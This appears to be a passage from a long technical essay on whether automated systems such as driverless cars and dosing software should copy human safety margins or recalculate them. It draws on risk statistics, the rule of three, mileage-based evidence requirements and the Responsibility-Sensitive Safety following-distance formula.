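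Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA worries too much about the harm from approving a drug and too little about the harm from withholding one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Some doctors who prescribe half doses may have the same motive. A machine that copied them would withhold part of the treatment even though it has no career to protect.

Safety margins also compound when several people each add a small one. In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised the way American agencies estimated cancer risks. If a risk is the product of five factors and analysts double each one to be safe, the result is 32 times too high. For one dry-cleaning fluid, the estimate varied 35,000-fold depending on which of two plausible values analysts chose for each of three factors. Because some risks were exaggerated more than others,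 agencies could regulate small dangers strictly while tolerating larger ones, and the public might be less safe overall.

Engineers can make the same mistake with the margin formula if they calculate separate margins for a person's or machine's own error and for outside variation, then add them. In the worked example, the person's margin would then be 3.09 × (0.5 + 0.4) = 2.78 instead of 1.98, and the risk would be about 1 in 140,000, a level nobody chose. A car that copies a driver's gap and then adds an engineered reserve stacks margins in much the same way.

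How much this matters depends on how much harm the extra caution does. Too long a gap on the motorway mostly wastes road space and a little time, whereas too low a dose may leave a patient unprotected. Excess caution is therefore a much stronger reason to recalculate the doctor's margin than the driver's.

### Margins in the wrong places

People's margins also reflect their own weaknesses. A driver may leave a larger gap late at night because they are tired, and a car that copies them will do the same even though it doesn't get tired. The car also won't learn to take extra care with things that are easy for people but hard for machines.

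In November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). An earlier recall followed several incidents in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Most drivers need no special margin at a closed ramp, so recordings of their driving contain no such margin for an AI to copy.

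A longer gap to the car ahead wouldn't have helped in these cases. A machine that misreads roadworks may need to slow down near cones or avoid the route. Neither response would come from a formula for the size of a margin, because someone first has to notice the weakness.

Some machines, like people, are worse at spotting objects in the dark. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested a program that detects objects in camera images, gives each detection a confidence score, and ignores those that score below a threshold. With a threshold set on clear days to miss no more than 20% of objects, the program missed 28% to 36% at night. Lower thresholds brought the misses back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car can't brake for all of those, so one that relied on this program alone would need extra room in the dark, as people do.

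Taylor and colleagues propose the usual method of weighing the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. If one missed object is as bad as 19 false alarms, the software should keep any find with at least a 5% chance of being real.

If errors vary this much with conditions, a single fixed margin will be wrong most of the time. *Optimal Battery Bidding under Decision-Dependent State-of-Charge Uncertainties* (2026) deals with a grid battery whose level of charge is uncertain. A fixed margin made the operator bid too cautiously in the electricity market. A margin that changed with the uncertainty could be narrower when the estimate was accurate, and the controller could also steer the battery towards charge levels where the estimate was more accurate. A car might similarly move to where its sensors have a better view.

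People adjust their margins to conditions, but not always in the right direction, as with the drivers who followed more closely in fog. A calculated margin could do better if the numbers used to calculate it are right.

### Errors that don't follow the bell curve

If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests this against recordings of human drivers and automated cars from the United States, Europe and China. The paper uses a network trained to predict each vehicle's next acceleration and the likely spread around it, and counts how often the actual acceleration fell far outside that spread. On a bell curve, fewer than one in a million predictions would be off by more than five standard deviations. In the recordings, such errors were on average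 about 71,000 times as common.

A curve with a heavier tail fitted much better. In the one Chen and colleagues fitted to Waymo's cars, the 1-in-1,000 deviation in a given direction is about 13 standard deviations, rather than the formula's 3.09. The larger figure can't simply replace *z*, because it describes acceleration rather than distance to a hard limit, and the network may have underestimated the spread. Engineers who knew only the spread and assumed nothing about the curve's shape would need a margin of 31.6 standard deviations to guarantee a risk of at most 1 in 1,000, about ten times the formula's margin.

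Heavy tails appeared in both human and automated driving. They are a good reason to make calculated margins larger, but they don't show that the margins people keep are the right size.

The machine's own error and outside variation may not be independent either. A car that can't detect black ice overestimates its grip most when the road is slipperiest. In the extreme case where the two always rise and fall together, their spreads add directly, and the machine in the example needs a margin of 1.55 instead of 1.27.

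### Unfamiliar conditions

Engineers measure a machine's error under particular conditions, and the result may not hold elsewhere. This is a problem even for *conformal prediction*, a method with a mathematical guarantee. The method tests a trained model on new cases, then widens the model's answers (from one diagnosis to two, say) until they include the truth as often as required. The guarantee holds only if later cases come from the same population as the test cases.

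*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports on five models trained to recognise chronic kidney disease from the records of 400 patients at an Indian hospital. Each model's answers were meant to include the true diagnosis 90% of the time, and four of the five achieved this on other patients from the same records. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, the rate fell to between 21% and 25%. One model still gave a single answer for every Boston patient, and was wrong for about three quarters of them.

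The test was harsh because the disease was much rarer in Boston and the records there lacked seven of the 24 measurements, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from India. But smaller changes can also break the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that it failed when only the mix of diagnoses changed. Fresh test cases from the new setting can restore the guarantee, but only if someone knows the setting has changed and collects them.

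Systems that locate objects around a car have a similar weakness. Engineers can correct a detector's uncertainty estimates after training, but *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that when the sensor data were corrupted, the corrected estimates were almost as poor as the uncorrected ones. Corrections worked better when they accounted for how unusual a scene was, including in a test where a detector calibrated on Boston streets was used in Singapore.

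A machine may also fail to detect that it is in unfamiliar conditions. Taylor and colleagues tried to recognise the weather from camera images alone and could not identify fog. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's FSD fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance, and so fails to warn the driver in time. The investigation covers about 2.4 million vehicles, and its file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA (2026) wrote to Tesla in July asking for more information. If FSD does fail in this way, a margin based on the system's own estimate of its vision would have been too small in poor visibility.

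### Machines that misjudge themselves

The clearest recent measurements of how well AI systems estimate their own accuracy come from language models, which can state how confident they are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. The two best models scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and giving each guess a 25% probability.

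Other results are less encouraging. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reported about 98% confidence in its answers but was right about 82% of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 nearly matched its accuracy when the evidence was easy to find, and was slightly too high when the evidence was buried in other material.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open problems in geometry that it had at least an even chance of solving. It gave itself a 62% chance on average and solved 9 out of 87, or 10%. Its ranking of the problems was more useful. When a problem it solved was compared with one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher stated chance 71% of the time. A driving system with the same strengths and weaknesses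 could tell where it needed a wider margin, but not how wide to make it.

Engineers can check a machine's stated accuracy by comparing its measurements with those of a better instrument. They can make millions of these comparisons for a car's estimate of the distance ahead on an ordinary dry road. The machine's stated confidence matters more in rare situations, where few comparisons are available.

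Underestimating a machine's own error is more serious than overestimating it. If engineers believe the error is 0.1 when it is really 0.5, and give the machine a margin of 1.27, it will cross the limit about 1 time in 43 instead of 1 in 1,000. If they believe the error is 0.5 when it is really 0.1, the machine keeps 0.71 more margin than it needs, and its risk of crossing the limit is roughly 1 in a million.

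Advocates of recalculation can include this doubt in the calculation. If there is a 10% chance that the machine's own error is 0.5 and a 90% chance that it is 0.1, a margin of 1.52 keeps the overall risk at 1 in 1,000. That margin is 23% below the human one, rather than 36% below. But the 10% is a guess for conditions in which nobody has tested the machine.

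## The case for starting with human margins and cutting them on evidence

A developer could keep the human margin until someone has tested the machine, then shrink it a little at a time. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, compares driverless cars to teenage drivers, who need experience to become good but put other people at risk while they get it. The law lets teenagers drive anyway, with restrictions. At the time, American carmakers could sell at most 2,500 vehicles a year under a safety-based exemption from federal standards, and Congress was considering raising the cap to as many as 100,000. Kalra suggested allowing a smaller number first and raising the cap once the vehicles had proved safe on the road.

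No author seems to have worked out such a scheme for discretionary margins. The procedure below combines Kalra's staged approach with methods from drug safety and reliability statistics.

### The procedure

Suppose a developer's cars keep a two-second headway copied from people, and the developer would like to shorten it.

1. The cars start at two seconds. The developer needs no evidence to keep this gap, but anyone who wants a shorter one has to make the case for it.
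2. The developer works out what the gap is for. If 0.8 seconds of it makes up for slow human reactions, the developer can propose cutting that part. Any part whose purpose nobody can identify stays.
3. The developer measures the machine's own error in the conditions where the cars will drive, and an independent body checks the results. Measurements from dry roads justify a cut only on dry roads.
4. A few cars try a slightly shorter gap, such as 1.8 seconds. The developer first has to show that the harm would be small even if the measurements turned out to be wrong.
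5. The developer and the regulator watch for near misses, such as moments when the headway drops below one second. They agree beforehand how many are too many. Above that number, the old gap returns unless the developer can show that the cut was not to blame.
6. When the software or the driving conditions change, the two-second gap returns until the developer shows that the old evidence still applies.

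The burden of proof stays with the developer, because it has the data and because other road users share the risk without having agreed to it. American carmakers that want an exemption from the safety standards must already provide evidence that their design is at least as safe as a conventional one.

Starting with the human margin makes less sense for the half dose of apixaban. Clinical trials tested the labelled dose before any machine prescribed it, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever departs from the label.

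### How much evidence a cut needs

A clean record can be reassuring, but it takes a very long one to rule out a rare event. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

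*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when they read about operations with no complications. A surgeon who has done an operation 60 times without a disaster can rule out only a risk above 1 in 20. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should also ask how thoroughly and for how long anyone looked for harm.

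For driving, each mile can count as a trial. The American death rate was about 0.99 per 100 million miles in the first quarter of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), which means roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A developer would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 275 million miles would be needed for a slightly higher death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the same pace, a fleet the size of Waymo's in November 2026 could do it in less than four months.

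A car with half the human fatal-crash rate would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash. After one such crash, the distance required rises to about 474 million miles.

Slight harm from a cut is much harder to detect. Kalra and Paddock found that self-driving cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that they cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. By the same formula, detecting that a cut had made deaths 20% more common would take about 17 billion miles, or about 17 years even for the Waymo-sized fleet.

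Kalra and Paddock mention a more lenient test that would need less driving. This non-inferiority test checks only whether the cars are no more than a small amount worse than people. If the cars are really 20% safer and the public would accept up to 20% worse, the test takes about 2.8 billion miles, a quarter of the original distance. That is still far too much driving for a developer who wants to try a gap of 1.8 seconds next spring.

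### What near misses and simulation can replace

Developers can learn faster from events that are more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles falls to 161 million for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Near misses are even more common. If the regulator will accept one near miss in every 10,000 times the vehicle ahead brakes hard, 30,000 instances of hard braking without a near miss are enough evidence.

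A rise in near misses can expose a bad cut before anyone dies, but a low count is weaker evidence that a cut is safe. Koopman and Widen question how accurately minor crashes predict fatal ones, and think nobody will know until fleets have driven hundreds of millions of miles. A shorter gap also leaves less room to brake, which could raise the number of deaths per near miss. If that number rises from one in 1,000 to one in 500, deaths will double even if the number of near misses stays the same. The count will also leave out cases where a car nearly hit a pedestrian it failed to detect.

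In a simulator, engineers can repeat the same emergency stop at 2.0, 1.8 and 1.6 seconds and see where the crashes begin, without putting anyone at risk. Process engineers use a similar method to choose a back-off. In *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025) connected a real industrial controller to a simulated chemical reactor and used the simulated runs to check, with a stated probability, that the reactor would not exceed its limits by more than a set amount.

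Such a guarantee covers only the disturbances included in the simulation. A crash in a realistic simulator is therefore a good reason not to cut a margin, but a clean run is a much weaker reason to cut it. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and pilot studies alongside road tests, but expect some uncertainty to remain.

Some of the evidence will therefore have to come from cars already in use. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider this inevitable and offer a way to limit the risk. Their method, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) calls "confidence bootstrapping", restricts deployment at first and relaxes the restrictions as the cars accumulate safe miles. A rough version uses the rule of three. After 10 million miles without a fatal crash, the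 upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 3 per 10 million miles, so another million miles at the same gap should cause at most 0.3 fatal crashes on average, while driving another 100 million straight away could cause 30.

### When the software or the gap changes

These calculations assume that the car stays the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) restricts simple mileage statistics to an unchanging vehicle in statistically unchanging conditions. A shorter gap breaks that assumption. Some of the miles driven with a two-second gap were safe only because of the room the developer now wants to remove.

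Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much old evidence still counts after conditions change. In their example, a car has driven through the winter without failing and will now be driven in summer. The assessor starts out 80% sure that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 driving situations in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this to 89.9%. Those winter situations count for only about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

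That example is favourable because summer is probably easier. A shorter gap leaves less room for error if nothing else changes, so an assessor has much less reason to believe it is no worse than the old one.

Software updates raise a similar problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) doubts that data from earlier versions of machine-learning software can support a claim about a new version, because nobody can explain well enough how the models work. If the Waymo-sized fleet updated its software every month and had to restart its count each time, it would never reach 300 million miles, because even driving day and night it would cover only about 82 million between updates.

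Some evidence remains useful after a change, including records of how hard other vehicles brake and, if the sensors and the software that reads them stay the same, measurements of sensor error. Engineers can also replay recorded emergencies with a shorter gap, although they can't be sure that other drivers would have behaved the same way.

### Margins that grow as the view gets worse

When fog comes in, waiting for someone to restore the old gap would be too slow. A car could adjust the gap itself if it could estimate how well it can see. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this with a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text.

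Every two seconds, the model looks at an image from the front camera and chooses labels for the road surface, weather, time of day and artificial lighting. The system converts these labels into a friction coefficient and a visibility score *o*, which runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (perfect). It then calculates the minimum gap:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*<sub>L</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>L</sub>) + (*d*<sub>0</sub> + τ*v*)(1 − *o*)<sup>α</sup>.

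The first three terms give the distance the car would cover if, in the worst case, it accelerated at *a* for its response time ρ and then braked at *b*, which is lower on a slippery road. The fourth subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, which travels at *v*<sub>L</sub> and brakes at *b*<sub>L</sub>. The last term, the visibility margin, is zero in perfect visibility and rises to *d*<sub>0</sub> + τ*v* when the score is 0, so it is larger at higher speeds.

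The exponent α is at most 1. If it is less than 1, the first loss of visibility adds the most distance. (The paper describes the effect the other way round, but that would require an exponent above 1.)

Yang and colleagues tested the system in a driving simulator. Behind a vehicle moving at constant speed, its average gap was 24 metres on a clear day, 39 on a clear night with strong lighting and 48 on a clear night with none. At 90 km/h on the highway map, the headway grew from about 1.4 seconds by day to 2.6 on the darkest night. A version with fixed settings averaged about 24 metres in all conditions.

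In a harder test, the vehicle ahead braked sharply to a stop. A run failed if the car left its lane or stopped too close. Each controller had 18 runs in each condition:

| Controller | Dry, clear day | Wet, rainy night | Snow, clear night | Total of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limits | 18 | 9 | 1 | 28 |
| Rival system with a vision-language model | 18 | 14 | 9 | 41 |
| Fixed safety limits | 18 | 17 | 9 | 44 |
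| Limits that adapt to visibility only | 18 | 18 | 9 | 45 |
| Limits that adapt to grip only | 18 | 17 | 18 | 53 |
| Full VLM-CASE system | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

Most of the improvement came from adapting to grip. Adapting to visibility alone prevented only one more failure than fixed limits did, but it left more room on the wet road, where the average shortest time to collision rose from 2.7 to 4.6 seconds.

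By the rule of three, 54 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 18. The rate could be even higher, because the rule assumes independent runs and these were three repeats of 18 scenarios. The snow was a texture laid over the simulated road, with the grip reduced to match. After extra training, the model got all four labels right in 98.3% of new images from the same simulator, up from 42.5%, but real roads will be harder to label.

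Yang and colleagues calculate the gap from physics rather than starting from a human one. A cautious developer could combine the two approaches by keeping two seconds as the default and allowing a shorter gap only when the model detects conditions in which engineers have tested it. The car should also be allowed to keep more than two seconds when it can't see well.

### Too slow for some, too fast for others

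Those who would recalculate the margin object that the human starting point is arbitrary. A developer could as easily start from the Californian commuters' 1.3 seconds as from the recommended two. If evidence accumulates slowly, a car will stay near whichever figure its developer chose. This problem is serious when cutting the margin depends on counting deaths, but smaller when developers can use near misses or direct measurements to settle the question within months.

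They also object that people die because of delay. Kalra would allow driverless cars once they are safer than the average driver, and argues that waiting for nearly perfect ones would needlessly prolong the harm that human drivers do. But that mainly supports allowing the cars, rather than letting them follow other vehicles more closely. A driverless car can replace a drunk driver while staying two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. The objection is stronger in medicine, where a patient may have a stroke while researchers are still deciding whether to raise a cautious dose.

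Moving faster also has drawbacks. Koopman and Widen call it ethically controversial to expose today's road users to more risk in order to make future road users safer.

Those who would keep the human margin have the opposite worry, that cuts can each look harmless but add up to a harmful change, much as industrial plants can drift towards their limits. Suppose a developer shortens the gap ten times, and each cut makes deaths 5% more common. Together, the cuts make deaths 63% more common. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, detecting any one of the 5% increases would take about 240 billion miles of driving.

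Early cuts may also be a poor guide to the effects of later ones. In the earlier worked example, the person needed a margin of 1.98 and the machine needed 1.27. If the machine starts with the person's margin and cuts it in steps of 0.1, the first cut adds about 2 crossings of the limit per million occasions, while the seventh adds about 540.

One remedy is to set a lower limit on the margin in advance and compare every new gap with the original, not with the one before. Detecting the full 63% increase would take about 2.3 billion miles, roughly a hundredth of what a single 5% step requires. The developer would have to keep some cars at the original two-second gap for the comparison. Adding up a separate worst case for each cut would be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several rule-of-three bounds makes the result more cautious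 than the intended 95% level.

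## Following distance: how much depends on the driver's own limits

Anyone who wants to shorten the human following distance first has to decide which distance they mean. Driving manuals recommend one, the police enforce another, and most drivers don't keep to either.

### What drivers hear and what they do

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades how cautiously a self-driving car follows other vehicles using three figures for human drivers. Driving manuals recommend a headway of 3 seconds, German traffic law treats less than 0.9 seconds as dangerous, and drivers on American highways average 1.42 seconds.

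The first figure is second-hand, because Liu and colleagues' source for the advice in driving manuals is a 2001 conference paper on the headways that highway drivers prefer.

For the second, they cite Kruber, Wurst and colleagues (2019), whose *Highway traffic data* analyses drone recordings of about 110,500 vehicles on motorways near Cologne. The figure comes from the German system of fines. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, such as 45 metres at 90 km/h. This gives the recommended 1.8 seconds at any speed. According to Haufe's *A. Sicherheitsabstand*, a legal commentary, drivers must keep at least this distance, but fines start only when the gap falls to half of it, or 0.9 seconds. Above 100 km/h, a gap below three tenths of the required distance (0.54 seconds) also brings a one-month driving ban. In a case reported by Gesetze Bayern (2020),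 a court fined a driver 320 euros for following 12 metres behind another vehicle at 139 km/h, a headway of 0.31 seconds.

German courts disagree about how long a driver must follow too closely before it counts as an offence. Haufe reports that one court requires at least 3 seconds or 140 metres, while others punish even a brief lapse. A car programmed to hold a 0.8-second gap would commit an offence under all of these standards. In Sweden, police start fining drivers at a gap of 1 second, according to Zhu and colleagues.

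The third figure has the best evidence behind it. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, extracted 75,353 stretches of highway car-following from 98 cars with forward-facing cameras, driven in and around Michigan. They averaged each driver's headway, then took the mean across drivers. The middle half of drivers averaged between 1.21 and 1.60 seconds. On local roads, the mean was 2.07 seconds. The sample left out gaps of more than 90 metres, so it misses some of the most cautious driving. On highways, the typical driver had a headway of 0.44 seconds or less for 2.5% of the time.

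German drivers also follow closely. UDV, the German insurers' accident research arm, filmed motorway traffic with drones for *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024). In the left lane of two-lane motorways, more than 60% of gaps were under two seconds and 28% were under one.

*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) tries to separate habit from caution in headway data. It fits headways with a bell curve plus a long tail on one side, and interprets the bell as habitual close following and the tail as a deliberate safety margin. The tail grows with speed, but that may be because fast drivers have less traffic ahead of them. UDV found that 60% of gaps were over four seconds at speeds above 160 km/h, which it attributes to people mostly driving that fast when traffic is thin. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the curve whether a driver chose a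 long gap or had nobody to follow.

### Whether short gaps cause crashes

Keeping too little distance was the most common driving error recorded on German motorways in 2022, according to UDV. It accounted for 30% of recorded errors, up from 20% in 2010. But officials assign the cause after the crash, when it is obvious that the gap was too short for what happened. The figure doesn't show how many drivers kept the same gap without crashing.

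UDV also compared ten crash black spots with ten control points. In the left lane of three-lane motorways, 43% of gaps were under two seconds at the black spots, compared with 52% at the control points. This is the opposite of what we would expect if short gaps were the main thing that made a stretch of road dangerous. But the study compared places rather than drivers, so it doesn't show that short gaps are harmless. Crashes and short gaps both become more frequent as traffic gets heavier, which makes it hard to separate the effect of short gaps from that of heavy traffic. None of these figures gives the extra risk to a driver who follows at one second instead of two.

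Such a figure is hard to obtain partly because a short gap does no harm until the vehicle ahead slows down, which is why Kruber and colleagues call headway a latent risk. Physics mostly determines what happens once the vehicle ahead brakes hard, but how often it does so depends on traffic.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, which Liu and colleagues give as typical for a surprised driver, and then brakes at 6 m/s².

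| Headway | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2.02 s | stops just in time |
| 1.8 s | hits the leader at 29 km/h |
| 1.42 s | hits the leader at 48 km/h |
| 0.9 s | hits the leader at 51 km/h |

The speeds in the table are the differences between the two cars' speeds at impact. Near the top of the table, shortening the gap by a few tenths of a second turns a near miss into a serious crash. Losing the last half second makes the crash only a little more severe, because at 0.9 seconds the leader is still moving when the follower hits it. But more drivers will crash, since even those who react fairly quickly can't stop in time.

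Avoiding a crash depends heavily on the driver's attention. In a test-track experiment that Kruber and colleagues cite, 64 distracted drivers travelling at about 55 km/h received a warning when they were about 33 metres and 2.1 seconds from a collision. They could brake or swerve, but only a quarter avoided the crash. Hard braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped the car in about 17 metres, so a driver who only braked had roughly one second to react. A machine that reacted in 0.2 seconds would have stopped with 13 metres to spare.

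### The distance formula

Researchers at Mobileye and Intel introduced a set of driving rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) in 2017. Its best-known rule gives the smallest gap from which a car can always stop behind another one, if both behave within stated limits. The gap that Yang and colleagues adapted to visibility is this formula with one more term. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets it out with a proof. In the notation used for Yang and colleagues' version, it is

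*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*<sub>L</sub>²/(2*b*<sub>L</sub>),

or zero if the result is negative.

The symbols mean the same as before. The formula subtracts the last term, the leader's braking distance, because the leader also moves forward while it stops.

The proof starts from the worst case, in which the follower accelerates for its whole response time and the leader brakes at full force. Hasuo assumes that the leader can brake harder than the follower. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when the follower stops, so if the follower is behind the leader at both moments, it was behind throughout.

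For two cars at 25 m/s, with *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *b*<sub>L</sub> = 8 m/s², the formula gives the following, term by term:

| | Response 1.0 s | Response 0.2 s | No delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response | 25.0 m | 5.0 m | 0 m |
| Extra from accelerating | 1.0 m | 0.04 m | 0 m |
| Follower's braking distance | 60.8 m | 53.8 m | 52.1 m |
| Minus leader's braking distance | 39.1 m | 39.1 m | 39.1 m |
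| Gap needed | 47.7 m | 19.7 m | 13.0 m |
| Headway | 1.91 s | 0.79 s | 0.52 s |

A driver with a one-second response needs a following distance of 47.7 metres, of which 34.7 metres, or 73%, cover the response time. A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds can give up most of that 34.7 metres. Even a machine that reacts instantly needs the other 13 metres, because the leader stops in 39.1 metres and the follower needs 52.1.

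A car following at the middle column's 19.7 metres would have a mathematical proof of safety but would still be breaking German law, because fines at this speed begin below 22.5 metres. It would have to add 2.8 metres to the distance the formula gives.

The formula also works in reverse. Under the same assumptions, each of the human figures is safe up to a certain response time:

| | Headway | Longest response time it covers |
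|---|---|---|
| Advice in driving manuals | 3.0 s | 1.74 s |
| German half-speedometer rule | 1.8 s | 0.93 s |
| Mean on American highways | 1.42 s | 0.66 s |
| German fines begin | 0.9 s | 0.28 s |

Liu and colleagues put the response time at about 0.7 seconds for drivers who expect to brake and 1.5 seconds for those taken by surprise. So the manuals' advice covers a surprised driver, while the gap people actually keep is barely enough for an alert one. A surprised driver needs 2.6 seconds by this formula. (The earlier figure was 2.02 because that driver wasn't accelerating when the leader braked.)

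This suggests that the manuals' three seconds are mostly a margin for the driver's own error, and a good candidate for recalculation. It is harder to say the same of the 1.42 seconds, because people who follow that closely already assume the leader won't brake as hard as it can. A machine that copied their following distance would depend on the same assumption.

### What the formula leaves open

The required gap depends on the braking rates, and the sources disagree on what *b* stands for. Hasuo describes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, and gives sample values of 0.3 seconds for the response time and braking rates of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. With these values, the required gap at 25 m/s is 50.4 metres, or 2.0 seconds. A car that reacts several times faster than a person therefore still needs the familiar two-second gap, because it brakes gently.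 If it braked as hard as it could in an emergency, it could follow much more closely.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, take *b* to be the least braking the car can be relied on to achieve in a panic stop. Intel, which helped develop RSS, paid for the work and employed one of the three, yet most of the paper is about what can go wrong. Brakes fade when they overheat and lose force when they are wet or worn. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes and the tyres press less firmly on the road. In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for stopping. In snow, the leader's tyres may run in a cleared track while the follower's are slightly to one side, on ice.

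Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap for two cars at 25 m/s with a response time of half a second. These are their figures for a leader that can brake at 0.7 to 1.0 *g* (1 *g* is 9.8 m/s²), with the headways added:

| Braking the follower can count on | Gap needed | Headway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 *g* or more | 16.7 m | 0.7 s |
| 0.6–1.0 *g* | 40.5 m | 1.6 s |
| 0.5–0.6 *g* | 52.4 m | 2.1 s |
| 0.3–0.4 *g* | 100.1 m | 4.0 s |
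| 0.05–0.1 *g* (ice) | 695.3 m | 27.8 s |

Across all the combinations tested, the gap ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres, so no single figure would suit them all. A car that always kept the longest gap would leave more than half a kilometre even on a dry summer road, which other drivers would not tolerate.

How quickly the leader can stop is just as uncertain. Owners fit better brakes and tyres, and a falling boulder can stop a car faster than any brakes. Elli and Weast (2021), in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements*, want regulators to define how hard a leader might reasonably be expected to brake. They warn against planning for a race car that brakes at 4 *g*. In the worked example, that leader would raise the gap for a machine with a 0.2-second response from 19.7 to 50.8 metres. At the other extreme, they show that with no delay and equal brakes, two cars at the same speed would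 need no gap, so the last 13 metres come entirely from the assumed difference in braking.

The formula can also fail when the follower brakes harder than the leader. Hasuo's assumption then no longer holds, and Koopman and colleagues found that the original rule can miss a collision partway through the stop. Suppose the braking rates in the worked example are swapped, so that the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 6, while the response time stays at 0.2 seconds. The original formula gives a gap of zero, because the follower stops well short of where the leader does. But the follower gets 0.8 metres closer to the leader before that, so it would hit the leader if the initial gap were smaller. Koopman and colleagues add a correction for such cases.

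For everything else they propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat dry motorway or icy hill, and proving a safe gap for each. The car then has to work out which set it is in. They acknowledge that uncertainty remains, but all of it is now in that one question, which engineers can test. The proposal also fits the simulator results for Yang and colleagues' system, where adapting to grip prevented far more failures than adapting to visibility.

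If the car in the middle column expects to brake at 6 m/s² but the road allows only 4, it needs a gap of 46.6 metres instead of 19.7. The shortfall of 27 metres is almost exactly the distance it saved by reacting in 0.2 seconds instead of one. A two-second gap, at 50 metres, would have been enough. Drivers who keep two seconds may be thinking only of their own reactions, but the gap also protects them on a slippery patch that nobody noticed. A machine that gives up the part of the gap meant for slow reactions also loses this protection, unless it can measure grip about as reliably as it measures distance.

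### More cars on the same road

The main practical benefit of shorter gaps is that a lane could carry more traffic. Elli and Weast, who both work for Intel, say thresholds that adapt to speed and braking ability can greatly improve traffic efficiency. Koopman and colleagues also object to very cautious settings, partly because such settings waste road space.

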